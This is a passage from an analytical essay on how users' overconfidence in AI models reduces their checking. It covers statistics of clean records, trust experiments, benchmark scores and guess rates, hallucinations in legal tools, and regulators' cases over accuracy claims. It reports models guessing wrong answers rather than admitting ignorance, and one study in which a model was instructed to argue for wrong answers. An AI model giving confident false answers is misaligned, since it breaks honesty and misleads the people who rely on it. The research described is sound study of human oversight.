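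In the fourth row of the table, the failure rate has fallen only from 5 percent to 4, but the user believes it is 1 percent and checks accordingly. Four times as many failures get through as when the user had the old model and accurate beliefs about it, and the total cost rises from 0.0292 to 0.0342.

Some mistakes about the failure rate do less harm. If the user believed the new rate was 3 percent, the total loss would be 0.0275, still lower than before the improvement. The user ends up worse off only if they believe the rate is below about 2.3 percent. If the true rate has fallen to 1 percent, even a user who never checks the model because they think it never fails has a loss of only 0.01. Overconfidence does the most damage when the system still fails often enough for checking to be worthwhile.

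Viscusi separates the two kinds of response in the same way. In Peltzman's theory, people take less care because they correctly see that they are better protected, whereas in Viscusi's own account of safety caps on medicine bottles, they do so because they overestimate how well the caps protect children. He argues that the second kind of response has more potential to make a safety measure counterproductive.

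### When other people bear the loss

The guarantee for accurate users does not cover other people. Suppose each uncaught failure causes other people the same loss as the user, and the user ignores their losses, as might a programmer who installs AI-written code on a system that customers depend on. When the failure rate falls from 5 to 4 percent and the programmer knows it, the programmer's own cost falls from 0.0292 to 0.0267 per use, but the customers' losses rise from 0.0083 to 0.0133. The combined cost rises from 0.0375 to 0.04. If the programmer believes the rate has fallen to 1 percent when it is actually 4 percent, the customers lose four times as much as they did at 5 percent.

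More frequent use has the same effect. If the programmer's beliefs are accurate, a fall in the error rate from 5 percent to 1 percent leaves the customers' losses per use unchanged. If the programmer then uses the model twice as often because each use takes much less effort, the customers' total losses double.

Insurers call a version of this problem moral hazard. Vrolix explains that insurance may make drivers less careful because an accident costs them less. In the checking model, if an insurer paid half of every loss, a user facing a 5 percent failure rate would catch 42 percent of failures instead of 83 percent, even though the system was no safer and the user did not think it was.

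Studies disagree about whether the extra risks drivers take when wearing seat belts harm other people on the road. Traynor's *The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities* describes the same disagreement about product safety in general. Many studies conclude that users' response to safer products increases the harm to others, while some find that it only reduces the benefit to users.

The people who take less care can also be among those harmed. Hoy and Polborn (2015), in *The value of technology improvements in games with externalities*, studied a game in which each player's outcome depends on their own precaution and the others' average precaution. They derived conditions under which a better safety technology leaves the players worse off. For example, if better brakes lead all drivers to speed up, each saves a little time but faces more danger from the others. A driver who slowed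 down alone would lose the time and still face most of the danger.

### Child-resistant caps

The best-known evidence for mistaken compensation comes from medicine bottles. In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration required child-resistant caps on aspirin and certain other drugs. In a 1984 paper, *The Lulling Effect*, Viscusi found no significant change in the trend of aspirin poisonings. Between 1971 and 1980, the yearly rate of painkiller poisonings among children under five rose from 1.1 to 1.5 per 1,000. Higher sales explained part of the increase, but 47 percent of it came from an unexplained upward shift that began in 1972.

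Viscusi estimated the effect at 3,500 additional poisonings a year. Wichita Liberty's blog post *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous* quotes his conclusions but wrongly describes these poisonings as deaths, although aspirin and its substitutes killed only 58 children under five in all of 1970.

Safety caps on aspirin could raise the risk from other medicines because parents do not take separate precautions for each bottle. A family that stops locking the medicine cabinet because the aspirin has a safety cap also gives its children access to everything else in the cabinet. Viscusi names acetaminophen as one product for which the risk rose. The harm formula omits this spillover because it covers one system at a time. Someone who loses the habit of checking because one AI model has improved might also check a weaker model less.

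Viscusi thought it "possible but unlikely" that fully rational choices could have had such a large effect. He believed the caps had lulled parents into thinking the bottles were childproof, when they were only harder to open. But he inferred what parents believed from the poisoning figures. Viscusi (1985) also reports in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* that parents left the caps off, which they could have done because the caps were a nuisance, whatever they thought of the protection. He also acknowledges that he could not separate the effect of the caps from other changes in behavior during the 1970s.

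Another piece of his evidence has a similar weakness. Most aspirin poisonings involved bottles with safety caps, and these bottles accounted for a larger share of poisonings than of aspirin sales. If families with small children were more likely to buy these bottles, that gap would have appeared even if parents were as careful as ever.

Public-health researchers mostly regard the caps as a success. *Unintentional Poisoning Among Young Children*, a 1983 report by the US Centers for Disease Control, found that emergency-room visits by children under five who had swallowed products covered by the packaging law fell from 2.9 per 1,000 in 1974 to 2.0 in 1981. Visits for products outside the law rose only from 3.2 to 3.3, which makes a large spillover unlikely. Deaths from aspirin and its substitutes fell from 58 in 1970 to 18 in 1978.

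These figures do not directly refute Viscusi, who asked whether poisonings had departed from their earlier trend. The emergency-room figures start two years after the aspirin rule, so they cannot show the trend before it. Deaths were also already falling. The pediatrician Paul Palmisano, in *Targeted Intervention in the Control of Accidental Drug Overdoses by Children* (1981), reports that the poisoning death rate among preschool children fell from 2.3 per 100,000 in the years up to 1963 to about 1.4 by 1972.

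The aspirin figures are harder to interpret because, at almost the same time as the caps were introduced, manufacturers agreed to sell flavored baby aspirin in packages of no more than 36 tablets. Between 1972 and 1975, reported aspirin ingestions among children under five fell by 41 percent and deaths by 63 percent. Palmisano credited both measures. He expected the caps to prevent ingestions and the tablet limit to prevent deaths, since it kept a child from swallowing a lethal dose. He also warned that reports from poison control centers were incomplete and generally unverified.

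Later estimates dealt with some of these problems. *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, a notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, credits the packaging of aspirin and oral prescription drugs with saving about 700 children since the early 1970s. The commission's staff allowed for the general decline in accidental deaths among children and for changes in consumption of these products. Packaging World's *CR packaging matters* reports a separate estimate by the commission that 460 children were saved between 1974 and 1992, or 45 percent fewer deaths than it would otherwise have expected. That study covered prescription drugs, which did not have the tablet limit, so it is better evidence for the caps themselves. However, the commission enforces the packaging rules, so it was judging its own work.

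Caps could also reduce deaths without reducing the number of poisonings much. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a review of child poisonings, describes child-resistant containers as a way of delaying a child until an adult can step in. A child who struggles with a cap may have swallowed fewer tablets by the time someone arrives. In the harm formula, the loss per failure would have fallen even if the number of uncaught failures had not. This would reconcile Viscusi's findings with the fall in deaths, though not with the fall in emergency-room visits.

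Both sides agree that adults often defeat the caps. Palmisano mentions "many disquieting reports" that more and more adults were not closing them properly. Budnitz and Lovegrove, in *The Last Mile* (2012), credit the caps with preventing more than a thousand deaths, but note that a fair number of children got medicine from bottles that adults had left open, or from bags and pillboxes that adults had moved it into. The caps probably saved lives, and careless use probably reduced their benefit. The evidence does not establish that the caps did net harm, or that false confidence caused the carelessness.

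Viscusi later found a case where people would take less care, but not enough to cancel the safety gain. In *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions*, Viscusi and Cavallo (1994) gave 200 people cigarette lighters with a child-resistant feature. The participants believed these lighters were safer, and there was no clear evidence that they overestimated the improvement. Viscusi and Cavallo then estimated how much less careful people would be, using the relationship between perceived risk and a variety of precautions. They concluded that the feature would prevent far more fire injuries than the loss of care would cause.

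Under the checking model, we would expect this result when people's beliefs are roughly accurate and a safety measure does not depend mainly on the user's care. The lighter study is also better suited to testing the explanation than the poisoning data, because it measured what people believed. However, it estimated injuries from those beliefs and precautions rather than from a count of fires.

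## What a long run without failures teaches users

People who use an AI model every day often have to judge its reliability from their own experience, and they mostly see it get things right. After a few months without a failure, many may conclude that it no longer needs much checking. Klebelsberg's new drivers similarly relaxed because they had not yet had any trouble.

### How little a clean record proves

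Suppose a model fails once per 1,000 uses, and a failure in one use makes a failure in the next no more or less likely. The probability of seeing no failure in n uses is

(1 − q)ⁿ

where q is the failure rate. For 200 uses this comes to about 0.82, so 82 of every 100 users will have a perfect record, even if they notice every failure. About 16 will have seen exactly one failure, which would suggest a rate of 0.5 percent, five times the true rate. The average over all users is correct, but far more of them will underestimate the failure rate than overestimate it.

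Clean runs are also fairly common with worse models. A model that fails once in 200 uses gives 37 percent of its users a clean run of 200, and one that fails once in 100 uses still gives 13 percent of them one. To find out what a clean run rules out, statisticians look for the failure rate at which it would happen only 5 percent of the time. They can then say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is lower. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly

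q = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − q is close to −q when q is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 200 clean uses, the bound is 3/200, or 1.5 percent. A user who wanted to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 would need about 3,000 clean uses.

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, and a user who had good reasons to expect a reliable model can keep expecting one. But the run without failures adds little to those reasons, because 200 uses without a failure are only 1.2 times as likely with a model that fails once in 10,000 uses as with one that fails once in 1,000.

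The calculation also holds only if future uses resemble past ones. Someone who has used a model for 200 routine emails without a problem has learned very little about how often it gets contracts wrong. If they start using it for contracts because of that clean record, they are relying on the record where it no longer applies.

### Rare events in experience and in writing

Psychologists have studied how people learn about rare events by testing whether gamblers choose differently when they have to discover the odds themselves. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to see what it would pay,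 before choosing one to play for real money.

One of the choices was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points, but 36 percent of the students who read the odds took it, as did 72 percent of those who learned from the buttons. A user deciding whether to check an AI model's work faces a similar choice, between a small certain loss and an unlikely large one.

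Hertwig and his co-authors concluded that people give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn from experience. They suggested that people who learn from experience underweight rare events because they stop sampling early, typically after about 15 presses in total, and are influenced most by what they saw last. Of the 25 students who learned about the 32-point loss from the buttons, 12 saw it less often than its probability implied. All 12 took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. Across all the problems, the outcomes in the second half of a student's presses predicted 75 percent of final choices, while those in the first half predicted 59 percent.

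Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that almost all of this effect is statistical rather than psychological. If 100 people press a button eight times and it pays a prize 2.5 percent of the time, about 82 of them will never see the prize. Those people do not know the prize exists, so they are not giving a rare event too little weight. When Fox and Hadar repeated the experiment with 46 students and also asked them to estimate the probabilities, the estimates closely matched what the students had seen. Prospect theory, the standard account of how people respond to written odds, fitted most of the students' choices when applied to those estimates.

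A later review of more than 70,000 choices, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig's *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, supports much but not all of this argument. When people decided for themselves how long to sample, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36 percent of trials. This was the largest cause of the difference between choices based on reading and choices based on experience, which was about 20 percentage points when one option was safe and the other risky. Some difference remained even when people had seen the rare event about as often as its true probability implied. The evidence that people give more weight to recent outcomes was mixed. Of 21 studies, ten found such an effect, nine found none and two found the opposite.

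For AI users, the two explanations call for different remedies. If people underestimate rare failures only because they have too little experience, a record pooled from thousands of users should correct their estimates. If they also give too little weight to what they have seen, some will remain careless even when their experience is representative. Under either explanation, users can become overconfident without misremembering anything.

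### Silent failures and the checking loop

The students with the buttons saw the result of every press. AI users often do not find out whether an answer was right, and a defect in generated code may cause no trouble for months. The failure rate they observe is

observed failure rate = failure rate × share of failures noticed

If a model fails in 5 percent of uses and its user notices one failure in five, the model seems to fail in 1 percent. The rule of three weakens by the same factor, so 200 uses with no noticed failures rule out only failure rates above about 7.5 percent, instead of 1.5 percent.

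The share of failures people notice depends partly on how much they check, so their beliefs affect the evidence they get. Lee and See described a similar loop in a 2004 model of trust in automation, which Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues summarize in *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*. In the model, people's trust influences whether they rely on a system, and what they see when they rely on it changes their trust.

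The checking model from the previous section shows how such a loop could gradually reduce checking. A user who believes the failure rate is b catches a share b/0.06 of the failures. Suppose the AI's true failure rate is 5 percent, all failures are silent, and after each month the user takes the rate of failures they caught that month to be the true rate. In the first month the user correctly believes the rate is 5 percent and catches 83 percent of failures, so the AI seems to fail in 4.2 percent of uses. In the second month the user catches only 69 percent of failures, and the apparent rate falls to 3.5 percent. By the tenth month the user believes the rate is about 1 percent and catches 16 percent of failures. Five times as many failures now get through as in the first month, although the AI has not changed.

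This decline would not happen with a worse model. A user who correctly believed that the failure rate was 6 percent would catch every failure and keep that belief. Lowering the failure rate from 6 to 5 percent could therefore start the decline, and the user could eventually miss almost every failure.

The user mistakenly treats the failures they caught as all the failures there were. Someone who knew they had caught 83 percent could divide 4.2 by 0.83 to get the true rate. But people rarely know what share of failures they catch, because they would need to know how many they missed.

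Visible failures can stop the decline because people notice them without checking. If one failure in five were visible in this example, the user's belief would settle at 3 percent, and they would still catch half of the silent failures. Outside information, such as a customer's complaint or an error rate published by a developer, can also interrupt the loop. Scheduled checks can too, if people carry them out however much they trust the system.

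When people do get feedback every time, failures strongly affect trust. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) had 75 people try to recognize pictures with help from an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. After each of 40 attempts, participants learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid. Trust rose when the aid was right and fell by more when it was wrong. It fell further if the participant's final answer was also wrong, so a bad recommendation that does no damage may do less to make people careful.

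People can misjudge an aid's reliability even when they can see it fail. Blaha and her co-authors analyzed an experiment in which 16 people searched aerial images with an automated aid that pointed to the target in 70 percent of trials. When the aid failed, its arrow disappeared from the screen. After more than a hundred trials in each of four conditions, participants on average still overestimated its reliability. Their estimates may have been closer to the rate they experienced than to the true rate, however. They could choose a slower, perfectly reliable aid when on-screen information suggested that the automated one would fail, and they were fairly good at this, so the automated aid probably worked more than 70 percent of the time when they used it.

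### Judging a model without feedback

People who never learn whether a model was right can still compare its answers with their own. On questions with two possible answers, a user who is right with probability a and a model that is right with probability m will agree with probability

am + (1 − a)(1 − m)

provided their mistakes are independent. A user who is right 80 percent of the time will agree with a 90 percent accurate model on 74 percent of questions and with a 60 percent accurate model on 56 percent. Agreement is therefore a reasonable sign of accuracy when the user is knowledgeable. If the user is right only half the time, they will agree with any model on half the questions, however good it is. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) proposed that people use agreement in this way when they get no feedback about an advisor.

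*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021), which predates today's AI assistants, tested whether people judge AI models in the same way. Online workers predicted whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their dates again, then saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer. For the first 20 cases, a pilot study had shown that most people would confidently give the same answer. The model gave that answer in 40, 70 or 100 percent of those cases, depending on the group. The workers never learned whether the model was right.

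In the ten cases that followed, people relied more on the model if it had agreed with them more often. This can mislead people who are confident but wrong, because a model that shares their biases will seem more reliable than one that could correct them. In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told people the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, which was either 50 or 80 percent. Reliance then depended mostly on that figure, and earlier agreement had little influence.

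In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the language model GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student's original answer. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, 95 percent accepted the model's final answer if it had always been right before, and 61 percent if it had always been wrong. In a second experiment without this feedback, the figures were 90 and 89 percent.

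The researchers ran these two experiments at different times, so they repeated the comparison with 420 students randomly assigned to get feedback or not. This time, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and on that question the model always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who discussed the questions with the model and got feedback, 67 percent gave in if the model had been right before, and 21 percent if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

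Without feedback, students relied heavily on the model from the first conversation, and their reliance did not change systematically over the next three. They seem to have arrived trusting the model, and only evidence of its mistakes made them trust it less. A long run in which users notice no mistakes may therefore mostly preserve the trust they already had rather than build it.

The study also made it hard for the students to judge the model's accuracy. They got about half of the 30 questions right, and the researchers arranged for the model to agree with each student on exactly half of the first four questions, so students could not infer its accuracy from how often it agreed with them. People who use a model in their own field might do better. The students were still somewhat sensitive to the model's mistakes. In the second experiment, those whose model had been wrong in all four early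 conversations rated it as more often incorrect than those whose model had always been right, with averages of 4.0 and 3.0 on a seven-point scale. Even so, the first group relied on the model just as much as the second.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) studied how people update their beliefs after simple AI recommendations. The experiment also gave participants no explicit feedback, and it found no learning over time in the aggregate.

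### Normalization of deviance

Organizations can make rules that keep people checking even when nothing seems wrong. *Toward a general theoretical framework for judgment and decision-making* suggests that workplaces have to enforce safety rules partly because people who make the same choice repeatedly come to act as if "it won't happen to me". But organizations may also relax their rules.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described the normalization of deviance, in which an organization departs from its safety standards, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. Her best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Shuttles had landed safely from earlier flights despite damaged seals, and managers came to see the damage as an acceptable risk. Unlike a user who never notices a failure, NASA had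 evidence that something was wrong, but the safe landings made it seem less serious.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied this idea to AI, as the programmer Simon Willison discusses in a December 2025 blog post. Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models "as if they were reliable, predictable, and safe", although the models do not follow instructions consistently and attackers can sometimes manipulate them. On this view, a company that lets an AI agent act without human approval and suffers no harm will come to see approval as unnecessary.

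The argument is plausible, and the statistics of clean records show why a lack of accidents would be poor grounds for such a decision. But it relies on an analogy with a case that Vaughan reconstructed after the disaster, and the experiments on trust and feedback were done on individuals rather than organizations. A company might also drop an approval step because its agents have become more reliable, or because approvals take too much time. To show that deviance had become normal, researchers would need to find that the company relaxed its checks more than the agents' actual reliability justified, and that it did so because nothing had gone wrong.

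## Accuracy claims, benchmark scores and product names

Users learn little about rare failures from their own experience, so a figure from thousands of trials should be a better guide. Developers, sellers and independent testers publish many such figures. *Stated accuracy* is the performance figure that a user gets before or during use, such as a benchmark score. Stated accuracy and product names that suggest a system needs no supervision can both affect how carefully people check a system they have never tried.

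### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for marking the results. A model's score shows how well it did on those tasks under the tester's conditions. Actual reliability depends on the user's tasks and conditions, so it can be higher or lower than the score.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, averages nine benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category, and its tests are mostly text-based and in English. The firm recommends the index for comparing models but warns that it "may not apply directly to every use case".

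The choice of tasks alone can change a benchmark score a lot. Testers want questions that separate the best models from the rest, so they drop those that nearly every model gets right. When Artificial Analysis did this to its test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, in October 2026, most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. Everyday questions are probably easier than the ones that remain, so a low score probably understates how reliable a model is in ordinary use. But a user's work may involve local rules or messy files that no benchmark includes.

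Marking rules matter as much. One of the nine benchmarks, GDP.pdf, has 100 tasks on long professional documents, with 1,275 marking criteria in total. A model passes a task only if it meets every criterion for it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best result in September 2026, with 33.2 percent, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). With about 13 criteria per task, a model with an independent 92 percent chance of meeting each one would also pass only about a third of the tasks, yet a seller could truthfully advertise it as 92 percent accurate.

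Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data, so that the model can succeed by recalling them. Developers can also tune a model to do well on a particular benchmark. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October that, as a safeguard, 60 percent of the index now rests on tests whose questions or answers are private. There was little sign of a problem on the AA-Omniscience benchmark, where Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* finds an average difference of only 0.2 points between 86 models' results on public and private questions.

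In a South Korean government contest, a model named Motif 3 got the highest index score of all the entrants but was eliminated on the overall assessment, according to *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?* (Seo, 2026), a news report on the value of the index. A dispute followed about whether developers were optimizing their models for benchmarks at the expense of general performance.

Testers also tend to run models at their best. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index with 65 points, a score it earned at its highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts the time per task at that setting at about 44 minutes and the cost at $26.54. The score does not apply to the faster and cheaper settings that a user might choose. The testers also retry a request up to 30 times if it fails for technical reasons, which is fair to the models and hides little from users, who would notice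 such failures anyway.

Finally, an average can rise while performance on one kind of task falls. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on the overall index but scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a benchmark of questions about code. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) attributes the drop to answers that left out key facts. Such omissions are usually silent failures, and a programmer who relaxed their checks because the overall score rose would do so just as these failures became more common.

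An overall score can also obscure differences between models. On an index from the research group Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra came first with 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

### How often models guess

For someone deciding how much to check, one of the most useful things to know is what a model does when it does not know the answer. It can admit this, which is a visible failure, or it can guess, which usually produces a silent one. AA-Omniscience measures this with what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. "Guess rate" is a plainer name for it:

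guess rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

Correct answers do not appear in the formula. A guess rate of 50 percent therefore does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. It means that when the model failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one half the time. To get wrong answers as a share of all questions, one has to multiply:

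share of questions answered wrongly = guess rate × (1 − accuracy)

where accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly.

The table applies this to three models that Artificial Analysis tested in October 2026. The index scores and guess rates come from its announcements, including *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 follows from its published net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The last column excludes partly correct answers.

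| Model | Overall index | Accuracy | Guess rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

Carbon and Opus 5.5 are one point apart on the overall index. Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but it also gives wrong answers more than three times as often. Argon has the lowest index score of the three and gives the fewest wrong answers. A user who relied on the overall index would be least careful with the models that give more wrong answers, at least for questions of this kind.

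In November, GPT-6.2 Astra moved into second place on the index with a guess rate of 59 percent, 48 percentage points higher than Carbon's. The index can hide this gap because the guess rate counts for only 5 percent of it. The gap is worth 2.4 index points, which a model can easily make up elsewhere.

The index can also hide improvements. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both scored 61 on the version in use in early September, but Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that month that the guess rate had fallen from 92 percent for Sol to 51 percent for Astra.

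The rate is easy to misread. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It also gives Google's older Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54 percent and a rate of 88 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent, so they cannot both be shares of all answers. By the correct definition, the model answered about 40 percent of the questions wrongly. A reader who took 88 percent as the share of wrong answers would have trusted the model far too little.

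Benchmarks are one cause of guessing, as Artificial Analysis (2025) argued when it introduced AA-Omniscience. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or no answer, so a model with any chance p of being right does better by guessing than by not answering. If a wrong answer loses a point, the expected gain from guessing is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so guessing raises the expected score only when p is above one half. Developers who compete for high scores on benchmarks without this penalty therefore have a reason to train models that always answer.

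Guess rates are also a limited guide to everyday reliability, because the questions are hard and the models have to answer from memory, whereas many people use AI models that can search the web. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports error rates for real ChatGPT conversations with web access. For the o3 model, 12.7 percent of claims were incorrect, and 22 percent of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the newer GPT-5 thinking model, the figures were 4.5 and 4.8 percent. Someone who relies on whole responses needs the rate for responses, and neither rate is comparable with a guess rate.

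### What people do with a stated figure

Most of the experiments on stated accuracy predate today's language models. They used simple prediction models that choose between two answers.

Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, used the speed-dating task that Lu and Yin later adopted. They gave some participants a figure for the model's accuracy on earlier data, ranging from 60 to 95 percent, and gave others no figure.

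*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports that participants who were not told the model's accuracy ended up agreeing with it in about 75 percent of cases. When they disagreed with it at first, they switched to its answer 30 percent of the time. A stated accuracy of 60 or 70 percent changed neither number. When the stated accuracy was 90 or 95 percent, participants relied on the model more, but still agreed with it in only about 80 percent of cases.

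By one standard, these people trusted the model too little. If someone agrees with a 95 percent accurate model in 80 percent of cases, and their disagreements have nothing to do with its mistakes, they will be right only 77 percent of the time, so they would do better to always follow it. The results at the lower end are more worrying for oversight, because people who learned that the model was wrong in 40 percent of cases relied on it as much as people who knew nothing about its accuracy. A high accuracy figure may therefore raise reliance more easily than a low one reduces it.

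According to He and colleagues, the accuracy figure stated at the start also stopped influencing participants once Yin and colleagues showed them the model's observed accuracy midway through the experiment.

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) tested a model that also gave a confidence score with each prediction. Online workers completed 40 speed-dating predictions in two rounds of 20, while the researchers independently varied the model's stated accuracy, observed accuracy and confidence. Higher confidence made people think the predictions were more likely to be correct, but it had no reliable effect on how often they followed them. Stated and observed accuracy both affected how often people followed the predictions, and observed accuracy generally had the larger effect once participants had seen the model perform.

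The researchers suggest that this may be irrational, because participants had seen only a few cases. A model that is right 80 percent of the time has about a one in five chance of getting 14 or fewer of 20 cases right. Someone who sees that result and disregards an accuracy figure from a large test is relying on weaker evidence. But some preference for direct experience makes sense if the large test used different cases from the person's own.

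Gaole He and colleagues tested whether people respond weakly to stated accuracy because they don't understand percentages. They gave 281 people a loan-prediction task with a model that was 75 percent accurate, and explained the figure to some of them with analogies from familiar fields. A second experiment, with 248 people, gave each person analogies from several fields. The analogies had some effect on how much people said they trusted the model, but did not help them follow it when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that participants overestimated their own skill at judging loans. That would explain why understanding the model's accuracy did not help, since people also need to know how accurate they are themselves. An overall percentage also doesn't show which answers are wrong.

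These experiments measured reliance rather than checking. Participants could follow the model or overrule it, but they could not verify its answer. A higher stated accuracy made some of them defer more often. Those people would probably also check less if checking were possible, but the experiments did not test this.

### Machines, tools and companions

People can also form expectations about an AI model without seeing a number. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American adults to watch one of three videos, each about five minutes long, or no video. The videos shared much of their content, but one presented language models as machines with a mechanism for generating text, another as tools for particular tasks, and the third as possible social companions. In the first experiment, with 470 people, those who saw the companion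 video attributed more mental capacities, such as having intentions, to the models.

The second experiment, with 604 people, also tested whether the videos changed how much people relied on a language model's answers when looking up facts. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. This is evidence that a product description can affect how critically people read the product's output, even if the description makes no claim about accuracy. But a careful reader can find a contradiction without any outside source, so the result gives little reason to think that the video would help with answers that are consistent and false. The participants had also just seen the video, whereas most users get their impressions of AI from many sources over months.

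The second experiment built on *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), which varied the answers themselves. In that earlier experiment, with 308 people, adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while adding sources made them rely less on wrong ones. A seller that shows sources may therefore help users find errors, provided they can tell whether the sources support the answer.

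### Legal research tools

Legal publishers offer AI tools that show their sources. The tools search a legal database, then have a language model write an answer from the results. After lawyers got into trouble for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, these companies had good reason to advertise that their products would not invent cases. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said its product avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content.

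Varun Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, tested these claims in 2024 and published the results in 2025 as *Hallucination-Free?* They asked the tools more than 200 legal questions. Some were ordinary research questions, and others contained a false premise, such as a ruling that a court never made. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

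By this definition, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17 percent of questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33 percent. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated on 43 percent. The specialized tools therefore hallucinated less than the general model, as their makers had said, but were far from hallucination-free.

The dispute is partly about what the promise covered. "Hallucination-free" could be true of the links even when a link leads to a real case that doesn't support the sentence citing it. A lawyer who reads the claim may decide not to open the link, although reading the case is the only way to find this kind of error.

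The hallucination rates are also hard to compare without knowing how often each tool gave a full answer. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on 17 percent of the questions, but Lexis+ AI answered about 65 percent accurately and Ask Practical Law AI only about 20 percent, because it often declined or gave an incomplete response. Excluding those responses, about one in five of Lexis+ AI's answers was a hallucination, compared with nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's.

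Magesh and colleagues measured how reliable the tools were, but not whether lawyers believed the advertising or opened fewer cases because of it. The publishers have also had more than two years to improve the products, so the percentages do not describe the current versions.

### Regulators and advertised accuracy

Two American regulators have acted against companies over specific accuracy figures. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software uses generative AI to summarize patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals had given the company patient data. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals.

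Statistics alone give some reason to doubt such a figure. By the rule of three, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to support it. The figure also depends on what the company counts as severe, but a doctor might read it as the chance that anything in the summary is wrong. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates such figures if it advertises them.

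The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, brought a similar case against Workado in April 2025 and made its order final that August. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the commission, independent testing on general text found it 53 percent accurate. This is an example of task selection, because the company had built the detector with academic writing but marketed it for much wider use. A customer who believed the advertisement would have expected 2 errors in 100 texts, rather than the 47 found in that testing. The order bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence.

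Both companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Neither regulator had to prove that anyone had become less careful, because the test in advertising law is whether a claim is likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them. The cases are evidence that stated accuracy can be far from actual reliability, but they do not show how much doctors or editors relied on the numbers.

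### The name "Autopilot"

Tesla's Autopilot is a better test of what people conclude from a product's name. The driver-assistance system could steer, accelerate and brake on its own, but Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay ready to take over.

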